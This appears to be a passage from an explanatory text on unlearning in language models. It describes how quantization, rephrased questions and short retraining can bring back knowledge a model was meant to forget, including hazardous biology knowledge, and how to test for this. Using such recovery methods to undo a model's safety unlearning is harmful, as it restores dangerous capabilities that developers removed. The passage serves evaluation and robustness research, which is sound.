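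The information often remains in the model after unlearning. Operators commonly compress models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values (16 at four bits per weight). *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on unlearning misinformation, reports that quantization can bring back 80% or more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3. QUAIL addresses this by training for changes large enough to survive the rounding.

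Rephrasing a question can also bring back a claim the model was meant to forget. *TULIP* (2026) found that two earlier methods, NPO and SimNPO, did much worse on rephrased test questions because they mainly suppress answers to the original wording. TULIP instead changes the model's internal state at the point where the answer can first be read from it. The effect survived rephrasing and rounding to eight bits, but weakened at four bits.

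Other recent methods hold up better. In *KUDA* (2026), forgetting largely survived rounding to four bits, though the model lost some general usefulness. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from a Llama model, and neither rounding nor further training on harmless text brought much of it back. The results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) are mixed. After rounding to four bits, a score for remaining knowledge of the news articles the model was supposed to forget rose from 19 to 29, while the score for books fell from 31 to 25. A developer therefore can't assume that forgetting will survive quantization without testing the compressed model.

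A fair test also needs a comparison model, because any model can learn the bridge's date with enough training on it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, recommends giving the same short retraining to a second model that never saw the data. If the "unlearned" model consistently recovers the information faster than the second model learns it, some trace of it probably remained.

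Even if the model successfully unlearned the date, it might keep claims that depend on it, so this would not be a withdrawal in the database sense. The model may have learned from other pages that the bridge is older than the tunnel, or that it was the first in the region, and no label connects those statements to the date. A test with rephrased questions about the opening year would not reveal them.

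The keeper can still stop the model's memory from supporting the claim in the store by setting d to 0 in the label θ·d. This also cancels any statements of the date that the model later adds from memory. People who ask the model directly may still get the answer 1931.
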